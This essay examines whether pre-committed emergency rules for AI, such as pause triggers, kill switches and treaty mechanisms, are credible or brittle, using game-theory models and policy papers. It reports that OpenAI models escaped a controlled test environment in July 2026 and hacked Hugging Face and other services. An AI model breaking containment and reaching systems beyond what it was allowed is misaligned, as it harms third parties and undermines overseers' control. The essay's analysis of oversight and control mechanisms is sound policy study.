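# Whether emergency rules for AI fixed in advance are credible or brittle

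## What it means to fix an emergency rule for AI in advance

Legislatures, armed forces and companies that develop advanced AI systems are writing rules for emergencies that have not happened. Some would halt work on an AI system or shut down a running one. Others would put a system into service without the usual checks, or let it act without a human. A pre-committed rule fixes, before an emergency, what someone will do if a stated condition (the trigger) occurs. The alternative is discretion, which means deciding at the time with no binding rule.

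In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised, when no emergency was under way, to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them outruns its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. OpenAI instead decided how to respond after an incident. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release.

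According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Its other stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that an upcoming model might reach one of the dangerous-capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it already had in place. But OpenAI cites no earlier rule that required a two-week pause after a breach of this sort or specified what training the pause would cover.

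### Why decide before the emergency

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on binding international rules for AI may become possible only once a crisis makes inaction too damaging. What governments adopt then will depend heavily on what they have prepared. One reason to prepare is that decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. The paper's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases. A full draft was ready years before governments aligned behind it, so they could then agree relatively quickly.

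The next difficulty is authority. Power tends to gather in a few people's hands during a crisis, and decisions come fast when others regard those people as legitimate. When others do not, Chatham House's researchers observe, responses "fragment or stall". Among their cases, the COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to this: the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, the standing of experts became a political matter, and governments responded in very different ways. A crisis can also cross borders where nobody has authority at all. In May 2017, the malicious software WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a single day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the technical credibility to coordinate the response there, though some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Internationally,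 the attack led to very little new governance, which the researchers attribute to no institution having jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

For AI the gap begins even earlier, with what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, looked at cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Some states have begun to address this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a Chinese standards body has adopted the country's four-phase disaster framework for AI.

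Governments and companies are also under pressure to keep going. The United States and China both treat a lead in AI as a national advantage, and critics of proposed moratoriums point to that race. Companies profit from speed and secrecy. Wilkinson and colleagues list these pressures as obstacles to agreement in ordinary times, but an executive or minister deciding during an incident whether to stop a valuable system would feel them just as strongly.

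Chatham House proposes that governments draft treaties in modular form, with the core obligations settled and the details open to adjustment. At home, governments would create contingency powers that take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions are met, such as the power to demand data quickly or to temporarily restrict a system's operation. Courts and transparency requirements would limit those powers. Developers would build in ways to interrupt or shut down their systems.

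Only part of this is pre-commitment. A draft treaty kept in reserve binds nobody, and the paper concedes that even the use of binding commitments in a crisis depends on political will at the time. Its evidence also supports preparation more strongly than fixed rules. The paper argues that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked (though it notes that others dispute this) because central banks, finance ministries and legal frameworks already existed and officials could use extraordinary powers. That is an argument for strong institutions, which may well act with wide discretion.

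Some evidence suggests that the people who would have to decide want a detailed plan as well as institutions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They faced a massive cyberattack which, a week later in game time, turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. The players wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Four two-hour games cannot show how real officials would behave.

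### The five parts of a rule

A rule fixed in advance has five parts: the trigger, the action that follows, who decides that the trigger has occurred, who may change the rule, and what the rule-maker stands to lose by breaking it. The rule-maker might lose money, reputation or office, or face legal penalties.

OpenAI's statement of August 2026 includes a small example of such a rule. If a top-priority alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff do not conclusively establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI pauses the activity. The safety, security and research teams judge the alert, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI describes this as its current implementation and can presumably revise it at will. It specifies no penalty for breaking the rule.

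A rule's provisions on who judges the trigger and who can change the rule deserve as much attention as the trigger itself. A company that judges its own trigger can avoid the required action without openly breaking the rule, by finding that the condition has not quite occurred. A company that can rewrite its rule at short notice can do the same by moving the threshold. Two rules with identical wording about dangerous capabilities may therefore bind their makers to very different degrees.

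Rules also differ in what they do with an AI system. A rule may restrict the system by stopping its training, release or use. Many developers' safety policies do this through an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or delay work on it. A rule may instead deploy a system in an emergency before it has passed the usual checks. Or it may provide for an override, an order or mechanism that stops, limits or replaces the system's normal operation or the normal human control of it. A shutdown order to a running system is an override, and so is a standing instruction that lets a weapon fire without human approval once communications fail.

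The temptation to cheat depends on whether a rule restricts AI or provides for its deployment. The rule-maker has to give something up when a restriction is applied, and so has a motive to deny that the trigger has occurred. With a rule for deployment, the temptation is often to declare an emergency, because an official who wants the system in service gains by doing so.

Rules also differ in what makes people keep them. A public promise depends mainly on reputation. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company as adopting its scaling policy unilaterally, so no other party signed it. A law or contract lets someone else, perhaps a court or a customer, punish a breach. Law can also provide pre-authorisation, which is legal permission, given before an emergency, for an official or body to take a stated action during it. Pre-authorisation doesn't require the action, so they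 may still choose not to take it.

The remaining way to bind a decision in advance is a mechanism that acts automatically. Chatham House distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip when a model's output meets certain conditions (for example, it helps someone overcome the main obstacle to a chemical attack), from kill switches, which bring a more immediate shutdown or pause. A manual kill switch leaves the decision to someone's discretion. It becomes a pre-committed rule only when its designers connect it to a trigger or another rule requires someone to use it.

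### Credibility and time inconsistency

An emergency rule is credible to the extent that others, such as regulators, rival developers and foreign governments, believe the rule-maker will follow it when its trigger occurs. Because credibility depends on their beliefs, a sincere rule-maker can still lack it.

One cause is time inconsistency, which occurs when the action that was best to promise is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. The standard example is the promise not to negotiate with hostage-takers, which *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) lists among the pillars of US policy on terrorism. The promise makes sense before any kidnapping, because kidnappers who expect to gain nothing have no reason to kidnap. Once they hold a hostage, refusing can no longer prevent the kidnapping, and a concession might save a life. The economist Mankiw explains in *Time Inconsistency* (2006)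 that kidnappers can foresee this, so they discount the promise from the start. His solution is to remove policymakers' power to make concessions, which would leave rational kidnappers little reason to take hostages.

The idea goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which worked it out formally for economic policy. Even a benevolent government that isn't weak-willed and knows exactly what is coming will generally want to change its plan when the time comes, because by then people have already acted on what they expected it to do. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004), a background paper to their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem requires neither a conflict of interest between a government and its citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

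A developer's promise to pause has a similar structure. The developer may win trust from regulators and staff, and perhaps some restraint from competitors, when it makes the promise. By the time the trigger occurs, it has already had much of that benefit, and stopping would set it back. The less it would lose by breaking the promise, the more tempted it will be to continue. Developers can respond by tying their hands, which means making a promise believable by making it harder or more damaging to break later. For example, a developer might sign a contract with a heavy penalty or give an outside body the power to stop a training run.

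### Brittleness, and two ways to fail

Brittleness is the tendency of a rule to be abandoned, or to do harm when followed, once events differ from what its drafters expected. Time inconsistency, by contrast, can undermine a promise even when events go as expected.

In RAND games run by Smith and colleagues, participants favoured mutually incompatible responses to the same cyberattack, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A plan with "massive cyberattack" as its only trigger would have prescribed the same response in all three cases. Rule writers can reduce this danger by adding branches, but only for circumstances they foresee. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule may direct policymakers to respond to different circumstances in different pre-determined ways and still be a rule.

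A rule can be credible, brittle, both or neither. Chatham House describes an international scoring system for the largest banks in which a score above a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and a capital surcharge, an extra financial cushion that the bank must hold. This rule is plausibly credible, because banks have good reason to expect the surcharge, and not very brittle, because imposing it on the wrong bank is a tolerable mistake. An automatic kill switch on an AI system would be both credible and brittle if everyone believed it would work but the system had come to run a hospital's admissions since engineers installed the switch. Patients might then suffer if the switch shut the system down.

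Mankiw gives an example of the opposite case, a promise that lacks credibility but isn't brittle. A professor announces a final exam so that students will study, but once they have studied, the professor is tempted to cancel it to avoid the grading. Students who see this may doubt the announcement, though holding the exam would almost never do harm. A rule can also be both brittle and hard to believe. Suppose a government declares that it will switch off every data centre in the country for a month after any serious AI incident. Few would believe it, and if the government followed through, the damage could easily exceed that of the incident.

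The two properties affect each other. Observers who expect surprises, and who think a surprise would make the rule-maker give up, will trust the rule less from the start. It is still useful to assess the properties separately, because a pre-committed rule can fail in two ways that need opposite fixes. The rule-maker may drop the rule when they should have kept it, as when a developer keeps training past its trigger because a competitor is close behind. Or they may keep it when following it does harm. OpenAI expects AI models soon to drive most security work, including defence against other models. If that happens, a strict rule to halt all advanced models after a breach could shut down the defending models as well as the attacking ones.

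The more someone stands to lose by breaking a rule, the more likely they are to keep following it, whether the rule is sound or harmful. An escape clause, which allows departures from the rule in stated circumstances or for a stated penalty, lets the rule-maker set aside a rule that has become dangerous, but also one that is merely burdensome.

Outsiders may struggle to tell which of these has happened. Someone who abandons a rule under pressure can usually point to a fact that its drafters did not foresee, since emergencies produce many such facts, and nobody can then observe what harm keeping the rule would have done. An escape clause written beforehand helps a little, because critics can check the stated reason against a list of accepted ones.

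## When others believe a promise about a future emergency

Having fewer options can be a strength in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling showed why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the sale of a house. A buyer to whom the house is worth $20,000 wants the seller to think he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, since any buyer would say it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would cost him over $21,000, so he would refuse. A seller who learns of the bet, and has no better offer, does best to accept $16,000.

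The bet works by changing what the seller expects the buyer to do, without the buyer ever paying the $5,000. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, quotes Schelling's summary that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Others have reason to believe a promise when the promiser will be better off keeping it at the time, given everything they would lose by breaking it. In the buyer's case, that loss is $5,000. The other side must also know about the loss, because a secret bet would bind the buyer without influencing the seller. Game theorists call a promise credible only if carrying it out would be rational when the moment arrives. In practice, as Patell and Guest note, an adversary may believe a promise that fails this test.

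### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make their words credible. Tying hands means arranging to suffer a penalty for going back on one's word, while sinking costs means bearing a cost at once, whatever one does later. An AI developer that gives a large sum to safety research to show that it is serious is sinking a cost. The money is gone whether or not the developer later pauses, so it has no effect on that choice. The gift can only be evidence that the developer is sincere, and only if an insincere one would not have given as much. Some actions both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money immediately and makes fighting more attractive later, because the army is better placed to win.

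In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made backing down too damaging will fight if the opponent stands firm, which makes the threat credible but also dangerous if the opponent misjudges it.

Fearon's main example of tied hands was the public threat. If voters would punish a leader for backing down, which political scientists call audience costs, a foreign government has reason to take the threat seriously. A published AI safety policy relies on much the same mechanism, with staff, customers and regulators as the audience. But historians and political scientists have had trouble finding audience costs in real crises, which is a reason to doubt that they make such policies credible.

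*The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of audience costs, the domestic political penalties leaders face for backing down from a threat. Leaders mostly avoid making unambiguous threats. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone made a threat. Authoritarian opponents don't interpret democratic politics in the way the theory requires. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises in which one side backed down and found little evidence that such penalties were crucial in any of them.

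Defenders of the theory have a good reply about selection, which Kenneth Schultz had set out in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Leaders who would be punished heavily for an empty threat avoid making one, so the leaders historians find backing down are disproportionately those who had little to lose by it. Experiments avoid this problem. In Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), survey respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. But disapproval in a survey is a much milder penalty than losing office. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, also found that disapproval shrank when the president cited new information as the reason for retreating.

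That last result is troubling for emergency rules. An emergency gives a rule-maker many unforeseen facts to cite, so breaking a promise may do the least damage to its reputation when the promise is needed. Most of this evidence also concerns threats to fight, whereas a promise to pause is a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment, by Takei (2025), in which audience costs made assurances credible too. The damage to reputation from breaking a public promise seems real but modest, and hard for outsiders to measure.

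### How high the price has to be

Suppose a laboratory promises to pause if a stated trigger occurs. Nobody knows in advance how much it would gain by continuing, but the gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The laboratory keeps its promise when the gain is smaller than what it would lose by breaking the promise. If it would lose 4, it keeps the promise 40 percent of the time, and if it would lose 8, 80 percent of the time.

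A rival must decide whether to pause as well. It gains 3 by matching a real pause and loses 5 by matching a false one. If *p* is the chance that the pause is real, the rival's expected gain is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5. It joins only if *p* is at least 62.5 percent, so the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 6.25.

| Price of breaking | Chance the laboratory keeps its promise | What the rival expects from joining | Does the rival join? |
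|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | −1.8 | No |
| 6 | 60% | −0.2 | No |
| 6.25 | 62.5% | 0 | Just |
| 8 | 80% | +1.4 | Yes |

Raising the penalty for breaking the promise from 4 to 6 makes the laboratory 1.5 times as reliable, but the rival joins only if the penalty rises slightly further. The rival's decision also depends on what it believes the penalty is, and it may be wrong. If the penalty is really 8 but the rival thinks 4 and 8 are equally likely, it puts the chance of a real pause at 60 percent and doesn't join.

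A credible promise can also fail when events change. If the temptation in the actual emergency can be anywhere from 0 to 20, a penalty of 8 makes the laboratory keep its promise only 40 percent of the time, and the rival would need a penalty of 12.5 to trust the promise. Sunk costs would not help, because a laboratory that had spent 8 in advance to show its sincerity, but would lose nothing by breaking its promise, would still break it whenever continuing offered any gain.

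### When two firms pause or race

The example leaves out how each side's choice affects the other's temptation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this for two profit-maximising AI firms with no government to restrain them. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and development itself costs nothing. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α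 is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

In this model, a firm paces when it advances exactly as fast as safety does. Whether the firms pace or race depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the model's actual risks. The results below are for equilibria in which each firm bases its decisions only on the current state.

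| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium. In no equilibrium do firms that start level at the threshold pace forever. |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. |

A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they prefer to race together when the danger is smaller than this. If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. When the danger exceeds that amount, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

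Promises matter most in the middle range of hazards. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm with a small lead that paces against a rival set on racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. Whether both pace or both race depends only on what each firm expects of the other. At lower hazards, a promise to pace would need to be backed by an outside penalty, and at higher ones the firms already have a selfish reason to pace.

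Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a race can itself deter a firm from breaking a promise to pace. They assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, and allow profits to take a more general form. Both firms pace until one departs, and then both race forever. Permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when each firm, at every capability level along the way, values it at least as much as mutual racing from that point. Each firm believes the threat because racing is the best reply once the other has started, so no court has to enforce it. In practice the rule would be brittle, because a false alarm would set off a permanent race. The model excludes false alarms by assuming that the firms observe each other perfectly.

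They then relax that assumption and let a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag gains a lead equal to 1 − *g* times the lag. With *g* at one half, a six-month lag gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. If it is at least the lower cutoff and the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor who tracks research inside the company.

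This version assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's test environment, is evidence against that. If hidden models are dangerous too, racing in secret is less attractive to the cheat, but it also exposes the rival to a risk the rival can't see.

### Why a mutual pause gets harder to sustain

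In an agreement between governments, the time available to catch a cheat may shrink even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities while continuing safety research. Meanwhile, their compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

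If the follower started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. The follower initially makes 81 percent of its progress through diffusion, by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, and diffusion falls toward zero as the gap closes. An honest pause would leave the visible gap between the countries unchanged, but a secret programme started later would have more compute and catch up faster, in 8.61 months after one year of pausing and 5.74 months after two.

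Gan models this as a game with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race, so complying is the better choice if the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. A detection rate just high enough to deter cheating would still give little protection against it, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

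As the window shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the assumed monitoring cost, deterring cheating costs 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, in month 18.9. After that, it costs more than the pause is worth.

How long the pause is sustainable depends heavily on other inputs. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the pause is sustainable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, when a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36. Doubling the cost makes the pause unsustainable from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the pause is sustainable only until month 10.9. A follower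 that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so the two could never sustain a pause at the baseline cost.

The threat to restart must pass the same test as any other promise. With the payoffs above it does, since racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6). But Gan also tries an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, a figure taken from the scenario that supplies the model's other inputs. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond, and because the follower can foresee this, no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the pause is sustainable only from then until month 10.4. Greater danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each firm slows down for its own sake, but in Gan's model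 it also protects a follower that cheats, because the leader is afraid to retaliate.

The specific months are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The game also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the underlying simulation the leader still finishes first after its scheduled restart. It assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that the countries never renegotiate. But the window shrinks as long as compute keeps growing while capabilities stand still, and this is the only assumption that result requires. In this model, a pause that also froze compute would therefore keep the window from shrinking.

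The result shows a risk in writing fixed standards into a pause. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year is strict enough at the start but can be too lax later. If the follower begins to cheat in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

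A promise is hardest to believe when its maker may become too powerful to punish. Patell and Guest consider the possibility that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way over every rival indefinitely. They accept that such an advantage may prove impossible and that rivals might fear it enough to attack first. They ask how the United States could show beforehand that it would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival.

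Others may doubt a country's promise about a future AI emergency for two reasons. Penalties for breaking the promise that look large today may be trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds, so evidence of good intentions now may be a poor guide to intentions later.

Their formal model adapts Fearon's. State A is either restrained, and gains nothing from using its advantage, or aggressive, and gains *V*. State B can't tell which, but it sees A's signal before deciding whether to start a preventive war in which each side would lose *c*. B would rather fight than fall victim to A's advantage later. If A ties its hands with a penalty *m*, due only if it uses the advantage, an equilibrium in which B stays at peace and A holds back exists if and only if *m* is at least *V*, which is enough to restrain even an aggressive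 A.

B doesn't learn which type of state A is, because an aggressive A would copy any signal that prevents the war. It wouldn't do so if it preferred fighting immediately to leaving its advantage unused.

In this model, sunk costs cannot signal restraint. To deter an aggressive state from imitating a restrained one, the upfront payment would have to be at least *V* + *c*, the gain from dominance plus the cost of the war avoided by paying. A restrained state would pay no more than *c*, so no payment it would make can distinguish it from an aggressive state.

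Audience costs are unlikely to reach *V*. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits, and foreign governments could do little to a country that had grown more powerful than they were. Patell and Guest therefore turn to what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the ability to break the promise. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the capabilities needed to overwhelm a rival, or systems that refuse to use those capabilities no matter who gives the order. An adversary that was sure of this would need no further reassurance.

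But nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would have to verify that the systems it knows about comply and that there are no secret ones. Ordinary scientific research by AI could still produce weapons that work without AI, and a restricted system might help to build an unrestricted successor. A restriction strong enough to survive from one generation of AI to the next would be about as credible as a commitment can get, but it would also be extremely brittle, since it could stop developers from correcting a system whose goals had turned out to be wrong.

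The paper is more optimistic when the adversary is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would abuse that advantage. Several weak measures together might then be enough to keep the adversary from attacking. The laboratory's rival in the worked example likewise needed only enough confidence to cross its threshold, not certainty.

### Devices that raise the price of breaking

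Some arrangements fall between reputation and outright foreclosure because they put something material at stake. In escrow, for example, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the promiser has kept its word. Patell and Guest point out that the promise loses its backing once the assets are returned. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The stake would still have to be large enough to deter a breach, and a sufficiently powerful country might take it back by force.

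Another device makes punishment the default. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. The same authors consider an AI version, in which key systems would lock or degrade if there were evidence of a first strike. A powerful violator could exploit a provision for halting the punishment, but without one, a false alarm could be disastrous. Automatic nuclear retaliation involves the same choice, with far more at stake.

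Hardware might also help enforce a rule. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) discuss secure areas of a chip that let outsiders verify cryptographically which code is running. The aim is to let AI agents commit to forgetting information, but a developer could in principle run a stopping rule the same way. This would avoid weaknesses they describe in older methods. Contracts can't specify everything and are expensive to enforce, and reputation requires accurate monitoring and patience. But researchers have found several ways to attack these secure areas.

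Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI emergencies. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside. The authority would timestamp the plans and compare them to find gaps and overlaps. Filers could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met. Filers with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts.

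In the worked example, a bond of 6.25 would bring in the rival if the rival knew about it. The trigger is the difficulty, because a company that writes its own trigger and has money at stake will prefer one that is vague or unlikely to occur, and will dispute any finding that it has occurred. Mengesha recognises that firms resist precise triggers because ambiguity gives them bargaining power, and that some may file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. A bond also penalises a company for departing from a plan that has become harmful, unless the plan contains an escape clause.

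The registry could be useful even without bonds, because each organisation could see what the others intend. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate agreements, in which participants had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it and understood the stakes. A registry can reduce uncertainty about what others will do, though not about where the real danger begins.

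### When both sides have bound themselves

Schelling's house buyer succeeds because only he has made a bet. Suppose the seller, who would otherwise take anything above $12,000, has also made one and forfeits $5,000 if he sells for less than $18,000. He would refuse $16,000 because it would leave him with only $11,000. The buyer would refuse $18,000 because his own forfeit would bring the cost to $23,000. The sale fails, even though any price between $12,000 and $20,000 would have benefited both of them without the bets.

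Vincent Crawford formalized this possibility in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit themselves to a demand, and each learns only afterwards how much they would lose by backing down. Trying can be rational for both, since the other may not have committed or may lose little by backing down. Sometimes both would lose too much by backing down, and they reach an impasse although neither has made a mistake.

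The more each side would lose by breaking its promise, the more credible its demand becomes and the harder an impasse is to escape. Gan's high-risk case shows how this could happen with AI. When an open race is the worst outcome for both countries, the first to commit irrevocably to advancing leaves the other preferring to wait. The other can foresee this, so it has reason to commit beforehand to answering any advance. If both commit without learning of the other's commitment in time, they end up in an open race.

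In an online essay, *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that if whoever commits first gains the advantage, everyone has a motive to commit before they have thought through the consequences or learned what others are doing. His argument is informal and concerns rational agents in general, including AI systems. Governments may be less prone to rushing, because laws and treaties take time and leaders often prefer to stay vague, as Snyder and Borghard found. But governments can also make conflicting commitments without racing, even when each commitment looks prudent to the people who drafted it. For example, one government might pledge to resume AI development unless its rival opens its data centres within thirty days of an incident, while the rival has a standing rule against admitting foreign inspectors in an emergency.

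Comparing plans before they become binding would expose such a clash while the plans are still easy to change. Mengesha's registry could do this for companies and friendly governments. Rival powers most need to compare plans, but they also have the strongest reasons to hide their thresholds and capabilities from each other.

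## How much room for judgment a rule should leave

In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) say a key reason policymakers hold back from strong exchange rate commitments is what they would lose by breaking them. The writers of an emergency rule for AI face the same choice about how much to leave to the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

Until 1977, discretion seemed to economists at least as good as any rule, as the economist Fischer recounted in 1988. If a rule prescribed the right action, a sensible official with full discretion could take it anyway, and could do something else when circumstances called for it.

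### What discretion gives away

That argument overlooks time inconsistency, which Kydland and Prescott illustrate with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody lived there, but if houses stood on the plain, it would build dams and levees to protect them. People who know this build houses there, and the government then protects them. It would have done better with a law against building on the plain. A hospital deciding how much to rely on an AI system may reason the same way if it expects the government to exempt essential services from any shutdown.

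In the two-period version of their model, society's welfare *S* depends on what people decide at each date, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and on the policy at each date, π₁ and π₂. An official with discretion at the second date treats *d*₁ as past, and chooses π₂ so that

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*d*₂)(∂*d*₂/∂π₂) = 0.

Each ∂ ratio is the change in the upper quantity when the lower one rises slightly. The formula means that no small change in policy would improve matters from that date on. But the best plan, seen from the start, has another term on the left:

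(∂*d*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*d*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*d*₂)(∂*d*₂/∂*d*₁)].

The part before the brackets measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect later, and the part inside them measures the value of that response to society. If either is zero, discretion loses nothing. If a promise to pause AI development affects nobody's behaviour beforehand, making it binding gains nothing on these grounds, though a binding promise may still protect the decision-maker from pressure.

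Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is inflation. They assume that

*u* = λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*) + *u*\*,

where *u* is unemployment, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, *u*\* is the unemployment rate when expectations are correct, and λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 1, inflation does damage equal to its square, and each point of unemployment does damage of 6. Once expectations have formed, another point of inflation removes a point of unemployment, so the government keeps inflating until the marginal damage, 2*x*, reaches 6. Inflation is then 3 percent. But people can work this out and expect 3 percent, so unemployment stays at *u*\* and the country suffers damage of 9 for nothing. A government that couldn't inflate would have had the same unemployment and no inflation.

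None of this requires a rigid rule, since a rule can set different responses for different circumstances. But this helps only when the circumstances can be foreseen and outsiders can check them.

### An escape clause with a price

Suppose that when a laboratory's trigger fires, pausing is worth 10 more than continuing in 90 percent of cases. In the other 10 percent, perhaps because the model is defending a hospital's network against an attack, pausing is worth 40 less. A strict rule of always pausing when the trigger fires is then worth, on average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 more than never pausing.

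Under discretion, a decision-maker facing commercial pressure judges every exception correctly but fails to pause in 60 percent of the ordinary cases, where pausing is right. The laboratory gets the benefit of pausing in only 40 percent of those cases, so discretion is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6.

Now suppose the laboratory can depart from the rule but incurs a penalty of 10 each time. If the decision-maker never gains more than 6 by giving in to temptation in ordinary cases, the laboratory will depart from the rule only in the exceptions, where doing so avoids a loss of 40. The rule is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

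If exceptions rise to 20 percent of cases, the strict rule is worth 8 − 8 = 0, discretion 3.2, and the rule with the clause 8 − 2 = 6. For a share *e* of exceptions, the strict rule is worth 10 − 50*e* and discretion 4 − 4*e*, so they are equal when *e* is 6/46, or about 13 percent. Nobody writing rules for a new kind of emergency is likely to know the share that precisely, and the clause makes the choice depend less on it.

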